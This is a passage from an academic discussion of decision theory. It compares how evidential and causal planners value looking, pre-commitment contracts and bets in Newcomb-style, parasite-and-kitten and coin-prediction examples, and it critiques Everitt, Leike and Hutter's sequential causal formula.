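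| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Both evidential agents refuse to look, and the causal agent is indifferent. The policy-evidential agent would pay up to $979,000 not to look, like the evidential agent in Skyrms's version. It values looking and then taking one box as much as not looking, but it knows that it wouldn't keep to that plan. The action-evidential agent doesn't count its later choice as evidence until it makes that choice. Looking is not evidence about the box in this model, so the agent's credence that the box is full stays at 0.5 when it considers looking, and it would pay only up to $489,000 not to look.

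The two evidential versions can also lead to different choices. In another example, half of all agents have a parasite that makes them fond of cats. Being ill is worth −10, and a doctor can remove the parasite for a fee of 4. An agent that doesn't see the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. Healthy agents always meet one and pet it with probability 0.2. Infected agents meet one with probability 0.2 and, if they do, pet it with probability 0.8.

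Neither evidential agent would pet the kitten. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it pays the doctor's fee. The policy-evidential agent, even before it meets a kitten, treats the fact that it wouldn't pet one as a sign of health. It values skipping the doctor at −3.5, so it skips the doctor.

The figure of −3.5 depends on an odd detail of the model. Infected agents that meet no kitten still make a meaningless second move, and we count that move as evidence about the parasite. Without that move, skipping the doctor is worth −5.1 and both agents pay the fee. The intended contrast between the agents returns if we instead use an agent's disposition towards kittens as the evidence. An agent that knows it would leave a kitten alone then assigns a probability of 0.2 to having the parasite, so skipping the doctor is worth −2.

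Everitt, Leike and Hutter find only one natural sequential version of causal decision theory, because intervening on later acts gives no further evidence about the next observation. Before the predictor acts, their causal agent will pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. It then takes one box and expects $700,000, compared with $501,000 without the contract.

However, their formula differs from the causal reasoning that led to a refusal in the coin bet. It weights the next observation by the agent's present credences but evaluates later steps using the credences the agent will have by then, which reflect its past acts. With the 95% accurate predictor who leaves heads showing for agents that ask, the bet will look worth 0.98 after a "yes" and 0.43 after a "no". Asking is worth −0.5 by the agent's present credences alone, but the formula gives 0.45 × 0.98 +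 0.55 × 0.43, or about 0.68, so the agent asks.

The formula also reverses the causal agent's choice when the predictor is 90% accurate and leaves heads showing for agents that don't ask. An agent that asks will decline the bet and get 0, while one that doesn't ask will value the bet at 0.7, so an agent using the formula won't ask. In both versions, this nominally causal planner makes the same choice as an evidential agent. A designer who wants an agent to ignore what its choice to look indicates must have it value every later step using the same present credences in the states, instead of using the values its later selves will assign.
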